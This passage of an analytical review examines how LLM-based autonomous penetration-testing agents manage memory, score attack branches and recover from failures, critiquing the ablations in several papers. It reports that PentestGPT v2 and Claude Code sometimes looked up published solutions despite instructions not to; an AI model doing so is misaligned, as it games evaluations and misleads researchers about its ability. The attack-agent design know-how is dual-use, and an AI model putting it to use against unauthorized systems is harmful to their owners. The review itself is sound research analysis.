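A useful further ablation would replace the language model with a simple coded planner and keep the five actions and both services. The attack-graph service can already recommend what to do next. If a program that followed its recommendations also succeeded in most networks, the model would be contributing little. Singer and colleagues tested Caldera, an automated attack tool without a language model, and found that it often attacked its own machine. But Caldera did not have Incalmo's actions or services, so that test can't show how much the model contributes when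 they are available.

The model does seem to contribute something, because successes ranged from six to nine out of ten networks with the same code. Stronger models may also need less of the expertise the code supplies. According to a later post from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could make progress in four of nine test networks with only standard tools.

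## Does an external record of the attack prevent lost progress?

Incalmo succeeded in one to five fewer networks when its model could not consult the external record of the attack or the route finder. Other designers rely on such records even more, because they think agents fail at long attacks largely by losing track of what they have found. A record can prevent mistakes caused by forgetting, but it helps with recovery only if it includes what failed and the agent uses that information to choose a different action.

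### How a long context fails an agent

An agent may need a password that it found thousands of lines of scan output earlier, and models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long text. *Context Relay for Long-Running Penetration-Testing Agents* (Vangeli, Brynielsson and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which performance began to fall at 10,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the model.

An agent can also repeat work it has already finished. In the current autonomous version of PentestGPT, a database keeps the full history, but the planning model sees only a selection that includes the open tasks, four recently closed ones and a few recent observations. *Big Enough to Break Out* points out that the planner may therefore repeat an early scan because it can't see the result, even though the scan is in the database. Repeated scans can also have causes other than forgetting. In one run,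 the planner kept ordering reconnaissance and never chose an exploit, which PentestGPT's maintainers blamed on dividing the work too finely.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more errors when they could see their earlier ones. It used a much simpler task than penetration testing, in which the model looked up numbers and kept a running total. Showing the model only the most recent turns helped, because no step depended on anything far back. In a penetration test, the same remedy could remove a password the agent found earlier. The problem may also matter less for newer models, since *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that it disappears when models reason before answering.

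### Four ways to manage the history

#### Summarising it

When the context grows past a threshold length, a model summarizes the older part, and the scaffold replaces that part with the summary. The scaffold usually keeps the latest exchanges in full.

The model has to choose what to record before it is clear what the attack will need. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, cites evidence that generic summaries drop details that later steps depend on. The missing detail may be the reason an attempt failed. Peng and colleagues describe a run in which the Tinyctfer framework recorded a failed input only as "BLOCKED" and left out the website's message about what it had rejected. That label might stop an agent from sending the same input again, but it doesn't help the agent correct the input.

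A summary can also preserve a mistake. If the model misreads a failed login as a success, the summary may still list the account as compromised after the output that would have exposed the error is gone.

Vangeli and colleagues tested a system, CHAP, that passes such a summary to a fresh agent. The summary covers the agent's position, a map of the network, the sessions still open and the approaches it has tried. The agent can request a handover, for example when it is stuck, and the program forces one when the context exceeds 30,000 tokens. They ran GPT-5.1 Codex mini on 11 single-machine targets, twice with CHAP and twice without:

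| | Without CHAP | With CHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Targets solved in each run (of 11) | 3 | 4 |
| Targets solved at least once in two runs | 5 | 5 |
| Average cost per target | $1.02 | $0.69 |
| Average rounds in successful attempts | 82 | 102 |

One more success per run could easily be due to chance. The saving is more convincing, and most of it came from failed attempts. Vangeli and colleagues attribute the extra rounds to lost detail, which forced each new agent to reorient itself. But CHAP may also have completed some longer attacks that would otherwise have failed, which would also raise the average number of rounds. The model can take in 400,000 tokens, so its performance may not have declined by 30,000.

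#### Storing facts

After each command, ordinary code or a model extracts items such as machines, services and passwords from the output. The scaffold saves each one as a separate entry, links it to related entries and updates it when something changes.

*Thinking in Graphs* (2026) describes a graph database whose links represent attack steps and what each step requires. In its case study, a single query returns an eight-step path that a model would otherwise have to piece together from its history. However, the query can miss a real path if the database lacks a link, or return a path that doesn't exist if a link is false.

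A false success may be the most damaging entry. If the database wrongly lists administrator access to a server, the planner will stop trying to get it and choose later steps that depend on it. The autonomous PentestGPT accepts an observation only if it is an exact extract from real tool output, which keeps invented results out of the record. This does not prevent an agent from misreading real output, as ARTEMIS did when it falsely reported a successful login based on a server response. *Thinking in Graphs* stores evidence separately from the links between facts, so an agent can at least check a doubtful conclusion.

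Intentest, which stores its attack state in a graph, succeeded in 88.2% of cases on a benchmark where VulnBot, whose agents share plain text, succeeded in 44.1%. But *Staying on the Attack Path* acknowledges that the two systems also differ in their tools and coordination, and that the graph can't be removed from Intentest without breaking other parts of the system. The comparison therefore can't show how much the graph contributed.

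#### Retrieving only what the task needs

The scaffold can also store the full history and give the model only the parts relevant to its current task. This should keep the context short without deleting anything, but the scaffold may still leave out a fact the model needs.

Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025) built TermiAgent around this idea in *Shell or Nothing*. It arranges the attack as a tree, with the target machine at the root, its services on the next level, and the possible attacks on each service below them. Each node records what the agent did there. When the agent works on a node, the program gives it only the records on the path from that node back to the root, so an agent attacking the web server doesn't see old output from the database. Mai and colleagues preferred this to searching for text with a similar meaning, because addresses, port numbers and commands contain little meaning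 to match.

TermiAgent also compresses each record to three levels of detail. The planner gets a short account of progress, while the component that writes commands gets an overview of earlier commands and their results. The program lists which branches the agent has and hasn't tried and can rank them by their chance of success. This list could directly help the agent recover from errors.

The weakness of the tree is that a discovery on one branch may matter on another. If the agent finds a password in the database and needs it for the web server, the path from the web server to the root would not include that password. Deng and colleagues' search-based agent can reactivate other branches when it obtains a new credential, and adding its memory raised the number of GOAD servers it captured from three to four.

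Mai and colleagues tested TermiAgent on 230 machines, each with one vulnerable service and up to seven harmless ones. Using Qwen3-30B, it gained control of 118 machines in at least one of five attempts. When they turned off selective retrieval and gave the model the whole tree, that number fell to 39. Restricting its collection of ready-made exploits reduced the number less, to 83.

Both versions had a record of the attack, one selective and one complete, so the test doesn't compare having a record with having none. It suggests that an agent can do much worse when it has to read everything it has stored. But the test covers only single machines, so the agent never has to use a password from one machine on another.

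Mai and colleagues conclude that selective retrieval is critical on machines with many services, because nearly 20 of the losses were on machines with eight services. However, TermiAgent also had the most successes to lose on those machines, 36 out of 50. It lost just over half of them, compared with almost three-quarters of its successes on the other machines. Its success rate rose from 40% on machines with one service to 72% on those with eight, although adding harmless services should make an attack harder. The groups of machines may therefore have differed in other ways, such as how easy their flaws were to exploit.

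#### Discarding the executor's context

Like D-CIPHER, Cochise gives each task to a new executor, which returns a summary to the planner. Cochise then discards the executor and its context. The planner and executor can both save findings and captured accounts in a separate store.

This keeps the executor's context short over hours of work. Happe and Cito add that it keeps faulty reasoning and outdated observations out of the next task. A fresh executor may therefore succeed where the previous one was stuck. But the summary can hide the reason for a failure here too. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) lists incomplete transfer of information between planner and executor among Cochise's limitations.

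A false success is also hard to correct in this design, because the planner receives the executor's summary, not the full output. A new context does not reset the network either. If the old executor locked an account, the account stays locked, and the new executor may not know why its logins fail.

### What thirteen frameworks remembered

Peng and colleagues concluded from their comparison of 13 frameworks that memory management is a key factor in performance. Eight of the frameworks show how much the designs vary:

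| Framework | What reaches the model | Score (of 130) |
|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Full history of short, separate tasks | 88 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | Graphs of tasks, evidence and conclusions | 83 |
| SickHackShark | Key notes, added to the context every round | 77 |
| XBow-Competition | Full history, later a summary and recent exchanges | 77 |
| Tinyctfer | Much the same, plus notes it can look up | 68 |
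| H-Pentest | A summary once the context exceeds 6,400 tokens | 48 |
| Cruiser | A shared file, updated at most every six rounds | 42 |
| CHYing | The ten latest messages after shortening | 40 |

CTFSOLVER, the best framework, had no mechanism for compressing its history. It divides the work into tasks that are usually too short to need one, and its context overflowed only when a tool produced a very large output.

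Several of the weaker designs discarded information too early or at arbitrary moments. H-Pentest summarised clues before the agent could test them. Cruiser checked for important findings only every sixth round and could miss those in between. CHYing often repeated operations because it kept only the last ten messages. It also had a tool for saving findings, but its developers never connected it to an agent.

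Writing notes did not help much if the model never read them. Tinyctfer's model wrote notes often, but Peng and colleagues found only two runs in which it read them. In one, it was writing up the finished attack. In the other, the notes led it to keep trying to exploit the wrong type of flaw. SickHackShark avoided the problem of unread notes by showing the model its notes every round.

Even LuaN1aoAgent did not always use its record. In one easy challenge, it kept trying to gain more privileges and ignored information it needed from the home page.

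These logs show how poor memory can ruin a run, but the frameworks also differ in their tools, prompts and division of work, so the ranking doesn't measure how many points memory contributed.

#### Combining two flaws

One challenge was a particularly good test of memory because the agent had to combine a file-upload flaw with a flaw in how the website builds its pages. Peng and colleagues ran the 13 frameworks and two plain coding agents twice each on this challenge. In 10 of the 30 runs, the agent did not find all the flaws. In 11, it found them but did not combine them, in 4 it tried to combine them and failed, and in 5 it succeeded.

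LuaN1aoAgent and SickHackShark succeeded once each, and Peng and colleagues credit their explicit records. Both agents also worked out the right combination in their failed runs. SickHackShark uploaded some test text and mistook it for the flag when the website displayed it. LuaN1aoAgent decided early on that the site used PHP, when it used Python, and its memory kept this error alongside the right plan, so the attack could not work.

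Peng and colleagues see these four runs as evidence of a stable ability, which seems too strong because the two plain coding agents also succeeded once each without special memory for penetration testing. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, three single-agent frameworks without explicit memory structures completed the challenge reliably.

The remaining success was CTFSOLVER's. One of its agents uploaded a file, and another, stuck on the page-building flaw, noticed the upload and combined it with the flaw. Peng and colleagues call this a coincidence, but it was still a recovery and a meaningful adaptation, because the second agent changed its approach after its own had failed.

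### A library is not a record

A record holds what the agent has learned about the network it is attacking. Many scaffolds also have a library of general attack knowledge, such as descriptions of known flaws, common passwords and tested exploits. Some combine the two, as VulnBot does by storing successful tasks and retrieving similar ones in later attacks. This should help only if the new target resembles the old one.

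Peng and colleagues removed the libraries from six frameworks and repeated the tests:

| Framework | Score with library | Score without library |
|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 83 | 90 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 |
| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 |
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much. LuaN1aoAgent's seven-point gain is one more success on an easy challenge and one more on a hard challenge. Cruiser's gain is larger, with six more successes on easy challenges and one more on a medium challenge.

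Peng and colleagues attribute Cruiser's improvement without its library mainly to the removal of a list of example passwords. With the list, the agent stuck to familiar patterns and often failed to get past the login page, but once the list was removed, it tried other guesses and found the right one. However, Cruiser had consulted the library in only 9 of 44 runs. Unless the passwords also reached the agent some other way, the library could account for all seven lost successes only if it caused at least seven of those nine runs to fail, so part of the gain may be chance.

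#### When documents mislead

A document about the wrong flaw gives the agent a plausible theory to pursue. In one challenge, CTFSOLVER and XBow-Competition both retrieved advice from the library on attacking login tokens, which had nothing to do with the solution. Both followed it before eventually giving up and examining the website's forms instead, and XBow-Competition spent considerable time on the tokens first.

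An incomplete document can have the opposite effect. In another challenge, an agent read about the right type of flaw, but the examples did not cover the unusual version on the website. When the examples failed, the agent concluded that the flaw was of another type and abandoned the correct approach.

An agent may not use an alternative it has retrieved. XBow-Competition once retrieved two kinds of advice, tried the first without success, and never went back to the second.

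#### When they help

Libraries were most useful when they contained a tested exploit for the target's exact flaw. One challenge used a known flaw in the Apache web server. The agent identified the flaw in 25 of 30 runs but could not fully exploit it in 17 of those. CTFSOLVER had a working exploit for this flaw in its library. It succeeded in both runs with the library and failed in both runs without it. No other system succeeded more than once.

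CTFSOLVER also runs its stored exploits against every page it finds, so it doesn't depend on the model to look for the right document. This improves the first attempt but doesn't change how the agent responds to a failure.

### Remembering what failed

A record of the attack mostly prevents one kind of error, forgetting. It raises *p* for steps that depend on old discoveries but leaves *r* unchanged.

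The record can improve *r* only if it changes what the agent does after a failure. An entry such as "login failed" might only prevent an identical attempt, while an entry that gives the cause can help the agent choose a better one. The planner also has to see the entry in time to act on it.

*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace et al.) tested whether more memory changes the result by adding a record of explored areas to two versions of PentestGPT and running them on three practice machines. In the autonomous version, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, code copied every observation into notes that the planner could consult before ordering more reconnaissance. In the older version, which ran on Kimi K2.5, the model listed new findings and dead ends after every round, and the program showed it that list in the next round.

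Neither record improved the outcome, and both added overhead. With its record, the older version took nearly three times as long to reason in each round. The lack of improvement is unsurprising for the autonomous version, which solved all three machines anyway and never showed the forgetting that the notes were meant to fix. The test therefore can't rule out a benefit in longer attacks, where forgetting is more common.

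The older version is more informative about recovery, since it never finished two of the machines and its record did include dead ends. In the stalled runs that the researchers could review, the agent usually still had the evidence it needed to make progress but never turned it into a specific attack to try.

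## Can a scaffold make an agent abandon a failing path?

An agent can record failed paths and still keep trying them. The original PentestGPT kept failed tasks in its tree but let the model decide whether to move on, and the model often didn't. PentestGPT v2, a 2026 system by Deng and colleagues, takes part of this decision away from the model. The program calculates a difficulty score for each line of attack and uses it to decide when the agent should gather information, attack or give up.

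Deng and colleagues argue that all Type B failures stem from agents' inability to judge difficulty while they work. An agent that can't tell whether a path needs 3 more steps or 30 has no basis for leaving it, whereas an experienced tester will try something else after five exploits fail. This explains premature commitment well, but it doesn't convincingly explain context forgetting, which PentestGPT v2 handles mainly with a separate memory.

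### Scoring a branch

PentestGPT v2 is a single agent whose program keeps the attack as a tree outside the model's context. For each branch, the program computes a Task Difficulty Index (TDI):

TDI = 0.3*H* + 0.3(1 − *E*) + 0.2*C* + 0.2(1 − *S*)

All four quantities run from 0 to 1, and a higher index means a harder branch.

- *H* is the estimated distance to the goal. The model estimates how many steps remain on each branch, and the program rescales the estimates so that the nearest branch gets 0 and the farthest gets 1.
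- *E* is the average strength of the evidence along the branch. A working password scores 1.0, a confirmed flaw with a public exploit 0.8, a software version with known flaws 0.5, and a guess 0.3.
- *C* is the share of the context window in use.
- *S* is the success rate on the branch so far, smoothed so that a single failure doesn't bring it to zero.

The program rescales the distances because the model is bad at counting steps. In a pilot study of 50 GOAD runs, its estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average, but they ranked the branches fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.71). However, rescaling can exaggerate small differences. If an agent has only two branches, estimated at five and six steps, their *H* values are 0 and 1, so a one-step difference, well within the model's error, adds 0.3 to the index.

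The agent attacks when the index is below 0.3 and does more reconnaissance on the branch when it is above 0.6. In between, the model chooses. If the index is still above 0.8 after three attempts, the program prunes the branch from the search and reopens it only if a new credential makes that worthwhile.

The index also affects which branch the agent works on next. The program picks the one with the highest selection score:

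promise + exploration bonus − 0.5 × TDI

Promise starts as the model's estimate of how likely the branch is to succeed. After each action, the program keeps 70% of the old value and adds 30% of a result score, which is 1.0 for a success, 0.5 for a partial success and 0.1 for a failure. The exploration bonus is √2 × √(ln *N* / *n*), where *N* is the total number of actions so far and *n* is the number on that branch, so it favours branches the agent has tried less. Both parts come from tree search, a family of methods used in many game-playing programs.

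### Three failed logins

Suppose again that an agent has found a password in a file and tries it on another server. The branch starts with a promise of 0.80, and the agent has *H* = 0.1, *E* = 0.7 and *C* = 0.3. Deng and colleagues do not give their smoothing formula, but the usual one adds an imaginary success and an imaginary failure to the count, so *S* starts at 0.50. If only *S* and the promise change, three failed logins have this effect:

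| Failed logins | *S* | TDI | Promise | Selection score before the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

If another branch has a promise of 0.50 and an index of 0.50, its selection score is 0.25. Without the bonus, the agent stays with the login after two failures and switches to the other branch after the third.

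The difficulty index contributes little to this switch. The selection score falls by 0.49, of which 0.46 comes from the promise and 0.03 from the index. Since *S* starts at 0.50 and has a weight of 0.2, failures alone can add at most 0.1 to the index of a new branch. The index rises sharply only if the model also increases its estimate of the distance. A model that keeps estimating that the next attempt will work would therefore keep the index low when the agent most needs a reason to leave.

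The exploration bonus matters even more early in an attack. After ten actions across all branches, a branch with one action gets a bonus of 2.15 and a branch with four gets 1.07. The gap exceeds the full range of the promise score, so ordinary tree search would often switch the agent to another branch regardless of difficulty.

The index still seems to help. In the tuning runs, the agent completed 68.4% of subtasks without the difficulty term in the selection score and 73.8% with it. The exact formula seems less important, since six sets of weights gave completion rates between 70.8% and 73.8%.

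### Can the index reach the pruning threshold?

The published scores make pruning surprisingly difficult. After three failures on a new branch, *S* is 0.20 and contributes 0.16 to the index. The lowest evidence score is 0.3, so weak evidence can contribute at most 0.21. The distance can contribute at most 0.30. The highest possible index is therefore

0.67 + 0.2*C*

which exceeds 0.8 only if the context window is more than 65% full. The program starts compressing the context as it approaches 40%, so this should be uncommon. At 40%, even an endless series of failures would raise the index only to 0.79.

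But Deng and colleagues report that the agent pruned 4.2 branches per machine. They also tested a threshold of 0.9 and found that the program wrongly pruned 1.2% of branches. By the published scores, a branch could pass 0.9 only if the context window was more than 95% full and, with the usual smoothing, there had been at least 19 failures.

The program that produced these results probably calculates the index differently from the published formula. If it gives failed steps an evidence score of zero, for example, a branch could reach 0.8 after three failures with the window just over 20% full. This doesn't invalidate the test results, but it makes the formula a poor guide to when the agent abandons a branch.

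### What the search added

Deng and colleagues measured the parts of the system by adding them one after another, using GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning:

| Version | XBOW challenges solved | Machines fully compromised (of 13) | GOAD servers captured (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shell | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With tools and search | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With tools, search and memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

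The tool layer covers 38 security tools. It checks a command's parameters before running it and returns the output in a fixed structure, so it mostly raises *p*, the chance that a first attempt works. It accounts for almost half of the gain on XBOW and none of the gain on GOAD. This fits the view that longer attacks depend less on getting commands right, though the gain on GOAD is only one extra server from search and one from memory.

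Results on the 13 machines varied by about one machine between trials, so the one machine that tools and memory each added could be due to chance. The two that search added are suggestive. Search's nine-point gain on XBOW is more convincing, since scores there varied by only two or three points.

That gain is also a little puzzling, because the short XBOW attacks have few long dead ends. Deng and colleagues attribute it to less trial and error. The ablation can't show whether the agent dropped wrong guesses sooner, which would be better recovery, or made fewer of them because the index sends it to gather more information when the evidence is weak.

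The order in which Deng and colleagues added components also matters. Adding tools alone did not improve results on GOAD, but search without tools might not have either, and they did not test that combination. They also added the tree search and the difficulty index together, so the ablation can't separate their effects. Their conclusion cites the ablation as evidence that the index helps beyond the tree structure, but only the tuning runs address that question, and those runs removed the index only from the choice of the next branch.

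*Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) objects that nobody can credit PentestGPT v2's results to its architecture without testing a plain agent on the same model. The plain-shell version partly answers this objection, but it was a weak baseline because its sliding window dropped the oldest text from its history. A current coding agent with better context management might have scored higher, in which case the other parts would have added less.

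### Changing course more often

Deng and colleagues also compared how the original PentestGPT and its successor behaved on the 13 machines:

| Average per machine | Original PentestGPT | PentestGPT v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches explored | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Backtrack rate | 8% | 34% |
| Steps before changing path | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| Successful changes of path | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The last row is the most useful for judging recovery. If every branch after the first counts as one change of path, the original succeeded in 0.4 of 2.2 changes (18%) and v2 in 2.6 of 6.8 (38%). So v2 changed path more often, and a larger share of its changes worked. These figures are rough because an agent can return to the same branch several times and the paper does not define a successful change.

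The comparison does not isolate the search, because v2 also has better tools, a knowledge library and a stronger memory. A change of path may succeed because the agent's tools work on the new path. Progress also creates more branches to explore, and v2 fully compromised 12 machines with GPT-5.2 while the original compromised 8. *Big Enough to Break Out* has a similar problem, because the old and new PentestGPT versions it compares differ in both model and design. It therefore presents the results as rising capability without attributing them to a cause. Backtrack counts for the four versions in the ablation would have been more informative, but Deng and colleagues do not report them.

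PentestGPT v2 combined search and knowledge to break into a target machine called Falafel. Both it and the original PentestGPT extracted scrambled passwords from a website's database. The original tried to crack them, failed 47 times and never tried another approach. PentestGPT v2 also started by cracking them, but after repeated failures it looked for other ways past the login page. Its library then supplied a document about a weakness in how the site compared passwords, and the agent got in without cracking any.

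This was a recovery and a meaningful adaptation. The search got the agent to stop trying to crack passwords, and the library supplied an alternative. With better search alone, the agent might only have switched to another approach that failed.

#### The fall from 58% to 27%

The claim that difficulty assessment cut Type B failures from 58% to 27% is weaker evidence because it is unclear what the percentages measure. The 58% is a share of 200 failed runs by five older systems, or 116 runs. The 27% can't be a share of a new set of failures, because Type A would then make up the other 73%, and Deng and colleagues say the Type A rate did not change.

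The figures are consistent if both are shares of the original 200 runs. Type B failures would then have fallen from 116 to 54 while Type A stayed at 84, so Type B would still make up 39% of the remaining 138 failures.

It is also unclear which runs the researchers repeated. If they repeated only the failed ones, some would probably have succeeded the second time without any change to the scaffold.

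### When giving up is the mistake

PentestGPT v2 failed on only one of the 13 machines, PlayerTwo, where it may have abandoned a path too soon. The machine runs a game service with its own communication protocol, which has no public documentation. The agent correctly identified the service and began to test how it handled unexpected input. After three failed attempts, the program pruned the branch.

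Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the index can't distinguish a hopeless path from an unfamiliar one. In both cases, the model estimates a long distance to the goal, the evidence is weak and the first attempts fail. Three attempts are very few for this kind of testing, which often takes thousands. But the researchers did not repeat the run with pruning turned off, so it's unclear whether more attempts would have helped. They might not have if the model had no idea how the protocol works.

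PentestGPT v2, running on Claude Opus 4.1, also competed in a live Hack The Box competition in 2025. It compromised 10 of 13 new machines, including all eight rated easy or medium. On the other three, leaving bad paths was not enough, because the agent ran out of branches to explore.

On GOAD, the agent may have had the opposite problem. It identified the right sequence of attacks for the fifth server but could not complete it within its token limits. If it had abandoned other branches sooner, it might have had enough tokens left to finish.

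The tuning runs put numbers on this trade-off:

| Index above which a branch can be pruned | Attempts required | Branches wrongly pruned | Attempts wasted on hopeless branches | Subtasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 8.4% | 2.1 | 71.2% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 5.2% | 3.4 | 72.4% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.8% | 4.1 | 73.8% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.9% | 5.8 | 73.2% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1.2% | 6.9 | 72.1% |

Settings that wait longer before pruning a branch wrongly prune fewer branches but waste more attempts. Completion rates differ by less than three percentage points between settings, and Deng and colleagues do not report how much the rates vary between runs, so the setting they chose may not be the best.

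How long an agent should keep trying a route before abandoning it probably also depends on the network. Wrongly abandoning a route does less harm on GOAD, which has many alternatives, than in an MHBench network with a single path to the goal.

Leaving bad branches sooner doesn't necessarily help an agent solve more tasks. In an ablation in *Staying on the Attack Path*, guidance that steered the Intentest system away from unlikely branches reduced the rounds needed in successful runs but did not change which tasks it could solve. Without the guidance, the agent took detours and reached the right branch later. Leaving a bad branch sooner raises the success rate only if the agent would otherwise have run out of time, tokens or context before reaching the right one.

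### Diagnosing failures instead of counting them

The difficulty index counts failures regardless of cause. A mistyped user name, an expired password and an unreachable server all lower *S* by the same amount, although the agent should respond differently to each.

Some systems change path in response to a specific cause. Zheng and Zhu's ZERO-APT changes path when preconditions are unmet, and it caps attempts at three per round. The agent can therefore leave a path that is certain to fail without first trying it three times. But this works only for causes that someone has written into the preconditions.

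*MazeRunner* gives the diagnosis to a language model. After a failed or unclear result, its Reviewer reads the task, the full log and the related findings, and assigns the failure to one of three causes:

- *An execution problem*, such as a wrong parameter. The planner corrects the task and tries it again.
- *A missing prerequisite*. The planner adds a task to obtain whatever is missing.
- *A wrong path*. The program blocks every task that depends on the failed one, and the planner moves to another branch. Earlier findings remain available.

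The second response gives the agent a useful alternative to persisting or giving up. For example, a login may fail because the agent first needs access to another part of the network. PentestGPT v2 might count such failures against the branch and eventually drop it, while MazeRunner can keep the branch and work on getting that access.

The approach depends on the Reviewer diagnosing failures correctly. If it treats an expired password as a typing mistake, the agent will repeat a hopeless attempt because the misdiagnosis makes retrying seem reasonable. The designers acknowledge that unclear tool output and network timeouts can still lead to wrong decisions.

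#### Removing the Reviewer

The ablation of the Reviewer used GPT-5.2 on the five targets that the full system had already broken into:

| Version | Subtasks completed | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Full MazeRunner | 73.5% | – |
| Without the stored tasks and findings | 58.8% | About 27% more |
| Without the Reviewer | 51.5% | Over 80% more |

The percentages are consistent with 50, 40 and 35 of 68 subtasks. The choice of targets favours the full system, but the token figures are stronger evidence. The version without the Reviewer used far more tokens and still completed fewer subtasks, so the Reviewer's benefit did not come from a larger token budget.

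The Reviewer also searches the output for user names, file paths and other clues that the executor may have missed, so removing the Reviewer removes both the diagnosis and some discoveries. Testing a version that still searches for clues but reports only that the task failed would show how much the diagnosis contributes.

#### Replanning in LuaN1aoAgent

*LuaN1aoAgent* divides the work similarly. GitHub user 1uzpk's public copy of the project describes a planner that edits a graph of tasks. When a path is blocked, the planner can retire that branch or add alternatives without rewriting the rest of the plan. A "reflector" sorts failures into four levels and checks whether the agent is stuck.

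Peng and colleagues consider this feedback more effective than that of the other tree- or graph-based frameworks, because each diagnosis changes the stored plan and can therefore change which task comes next. They base this judgment on logs and scores. Their ablations covered knowledge libraries, models and tools, but not the replanner.

The closest comparison is with the two plain coding agents they tested on the same 22 challenges:

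| Successful runs | Easy (of 18) | Medium (of 18) | Hard (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LuaN1aoAgent | 13 | 14 | 3 |
| Plain agent on Kimi CLI | 17 | 11 | 1 |
| Plain agent on Claude Code | 14 | 12 | 1 |

LuaN1aoAgent did worse than both on easy challenges but better on harder ones. Replanning could explain this, since it should help most when the first plan fails, but so could the framework's stored evidence. The two additional successes in eight hard runs could also easily be chance.

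### A retest on newer machines

*MazeRunner* also directly compares its system with PentestGPT v2 on ten Hack The Box machines released between February and April 2026, with 149 subtasks in total. Each system ran once per machine with each of two models, and only work done within the first 20 million tokens counted.

| System | Subtasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Machines entered | Subtasks with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Machines entered |
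|---|---|---|---|---|
| MazeRunner | 71 | 6 | 59 | 4 |
| PentestGPT v2 | 54 | 2 | 55 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 51 | 2 | 49 | 2 |

With Sonnet 4.5, MazeRunner completed more subtasks than PentestGPT v2 on six machines and the same number on the other four. With DeepSeek, its whole lead came from one machine. One run per machine is not enough to tell whether the advantage depends on the model.

The researchers told every system not to look up published solutions. PentestGPT v2 and Claude Code sometimes looked them up anyway, and the researchers discarded everything those runs did afterwards. Discarding that work helps keep the solutions from inflating the results, but it may understate what the two systems could have done without them.

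They also suspect that such lookups inflated the original PentestGPT v2 results. This is a serious concern for retired machines, whose solutions are easy to find online. It is less clearly a concern for the live competition, because Hack The Box withholds official solutions until the season ends, though unofficial ones may circulate earlier.

Deng and colleagues describe PentestGPT v2 as changing path after about five steps, but when the MazeRunner team retested it, it repeated operations and used about twice as many tokens as MazeRunner before its progress stalled. The team judged that giving up too early contributed to 11% of PentestGPT v2's unsuccessful runs, compared with 24% of MazeRunner's and 30% of Claude Code's. They found planning errors in 68% of PentestGPT v2's unsuccessful runs and 29% of MazeRunner's.

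One possible explanation is that the two groups tested different programs. The 2026 paper describes a single agent with a tree search, while *MazeRunner* describes PentestGPT v2 as a derivative of Claude Code that uses changing sub-agents, reviews its work and restarts. The open-source version that Deng and colleagues offered by August 2026 also runs a coding agent through a fixed series of stages. If the MazeRunner team tested a version without the difficulty index, the retest shows little about whether the index works.

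MazeRunner's failures show that an agent can diagnose why its attacks fail and still not find one that works. On a machine called Garfield, it spent much of its effort on common attacks against Windows networks and never tried the unusual route that would have worked. The researchers attribute this to the model's preference for common solutions. The Reviewer can explain why each common attack failed and recommend another branch, but the agent can switch only to an approach the model has included in its plan.

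## Do agents revise a failed strategy or repeat it?

An agent that switches to a new branch may still repeat its old mistake, for example by retrying a rejected password through another login program. A backtrack rate, such as the 34% reported for PentestGPT v2, doesn't show whether this happened. Finding out requires reading the logs to identify what the agent assumed in each new attempt.

Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) used language models for this reading in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*. They also varied who planned the attack, so their results are relevant to whether a good plan makes an agent more likely to change strategy.

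### One system, three sources of plans

In *Autonomous Adversary*, Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) built a system with an orchestrator that plans, a program that runs the commands, and a validator that compares the results with a success criterion and decides whether to continue, retry or stop. The orchestrator and validator are the same model. They found that the system completed more tasks with an expert's plan, but often failed whichever plan it used.

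Both scenarios take place in a practice Windows network with no active defender. In the first, the agent starts with few privileges on a workstation, while an administrator is logged in, and has to reach a protected file. In the second, it starts as administrator of one server and has to go through a workstation to reach the machine that manages the network's accounts. The second scenario involves more moves between machines and accounts.

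The plan came from one of three sources:

- An expert who had solved the scenario by hand supplied an ordered list of subtasks (nine in the first scenario, ten in the second) and a success criterion for each.
- The model wrote its own subtasks and criteria in advance, from a general objective.
- The model received the objective and whatever it could observe from its first machine, and set its next goals as it went.

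Five judge models then analyzed the full log of each selected run, identified the main obstacle and classified whether the agent had meaningfully adapted. Adapting meant revising its hypothesis, obtaining something it lacked, gathering evidence to distinguish between explanations, or adopting a substantially different strategy. Changing the syntax, tool, protocol or machine name while keeping the failed assumption counted as repetition. Because the results exclude simple corrections, they are not recovery rates.

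For the four models with the most complete data, the judges reported *no* meaningful adaptation this often:

| Source of the plan | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5 of 20 judgments | 20 of 20 |
| Model, in advance | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Model, as it went | 20 of 20 | 12 of 15 |

The first scenario suggests that agents adapt less as they take over the planning. The second does not fit this pattern at all.

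#### Four logs, not twenty trials

Each set of 20 judgments comes from five judges reading the same four logs, one per model. If the judges agreed about every log in the first scenario, the counts would mean that one, three and four of the four agents in each group failed to adapt. These differences are small. Between the groups with one and four failures, three of the eight agents adapted, and chance alone would put all three in the expert-plan group about 7% of the time.

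Lohrasbi and colleagues also kept only the run with the most verified progress for each combination of model, scenario and plan. These runs may include more successful changes of strategy than usual, or fewer failures that required one. They therefore don't show how often agents adapt in a typical run, and the researchers don't claim that they do.

The count of 12 out of 15 covers only three logs, because a provider's safety filter blocked one judge from assessing the log of Claude Opus 4.5. With that log included, the count could have been between 12 and 17 out of 20. The judges must have disagreed about at least one of the three logs, since the count would be a multiple of five if they had been unanimous on each.

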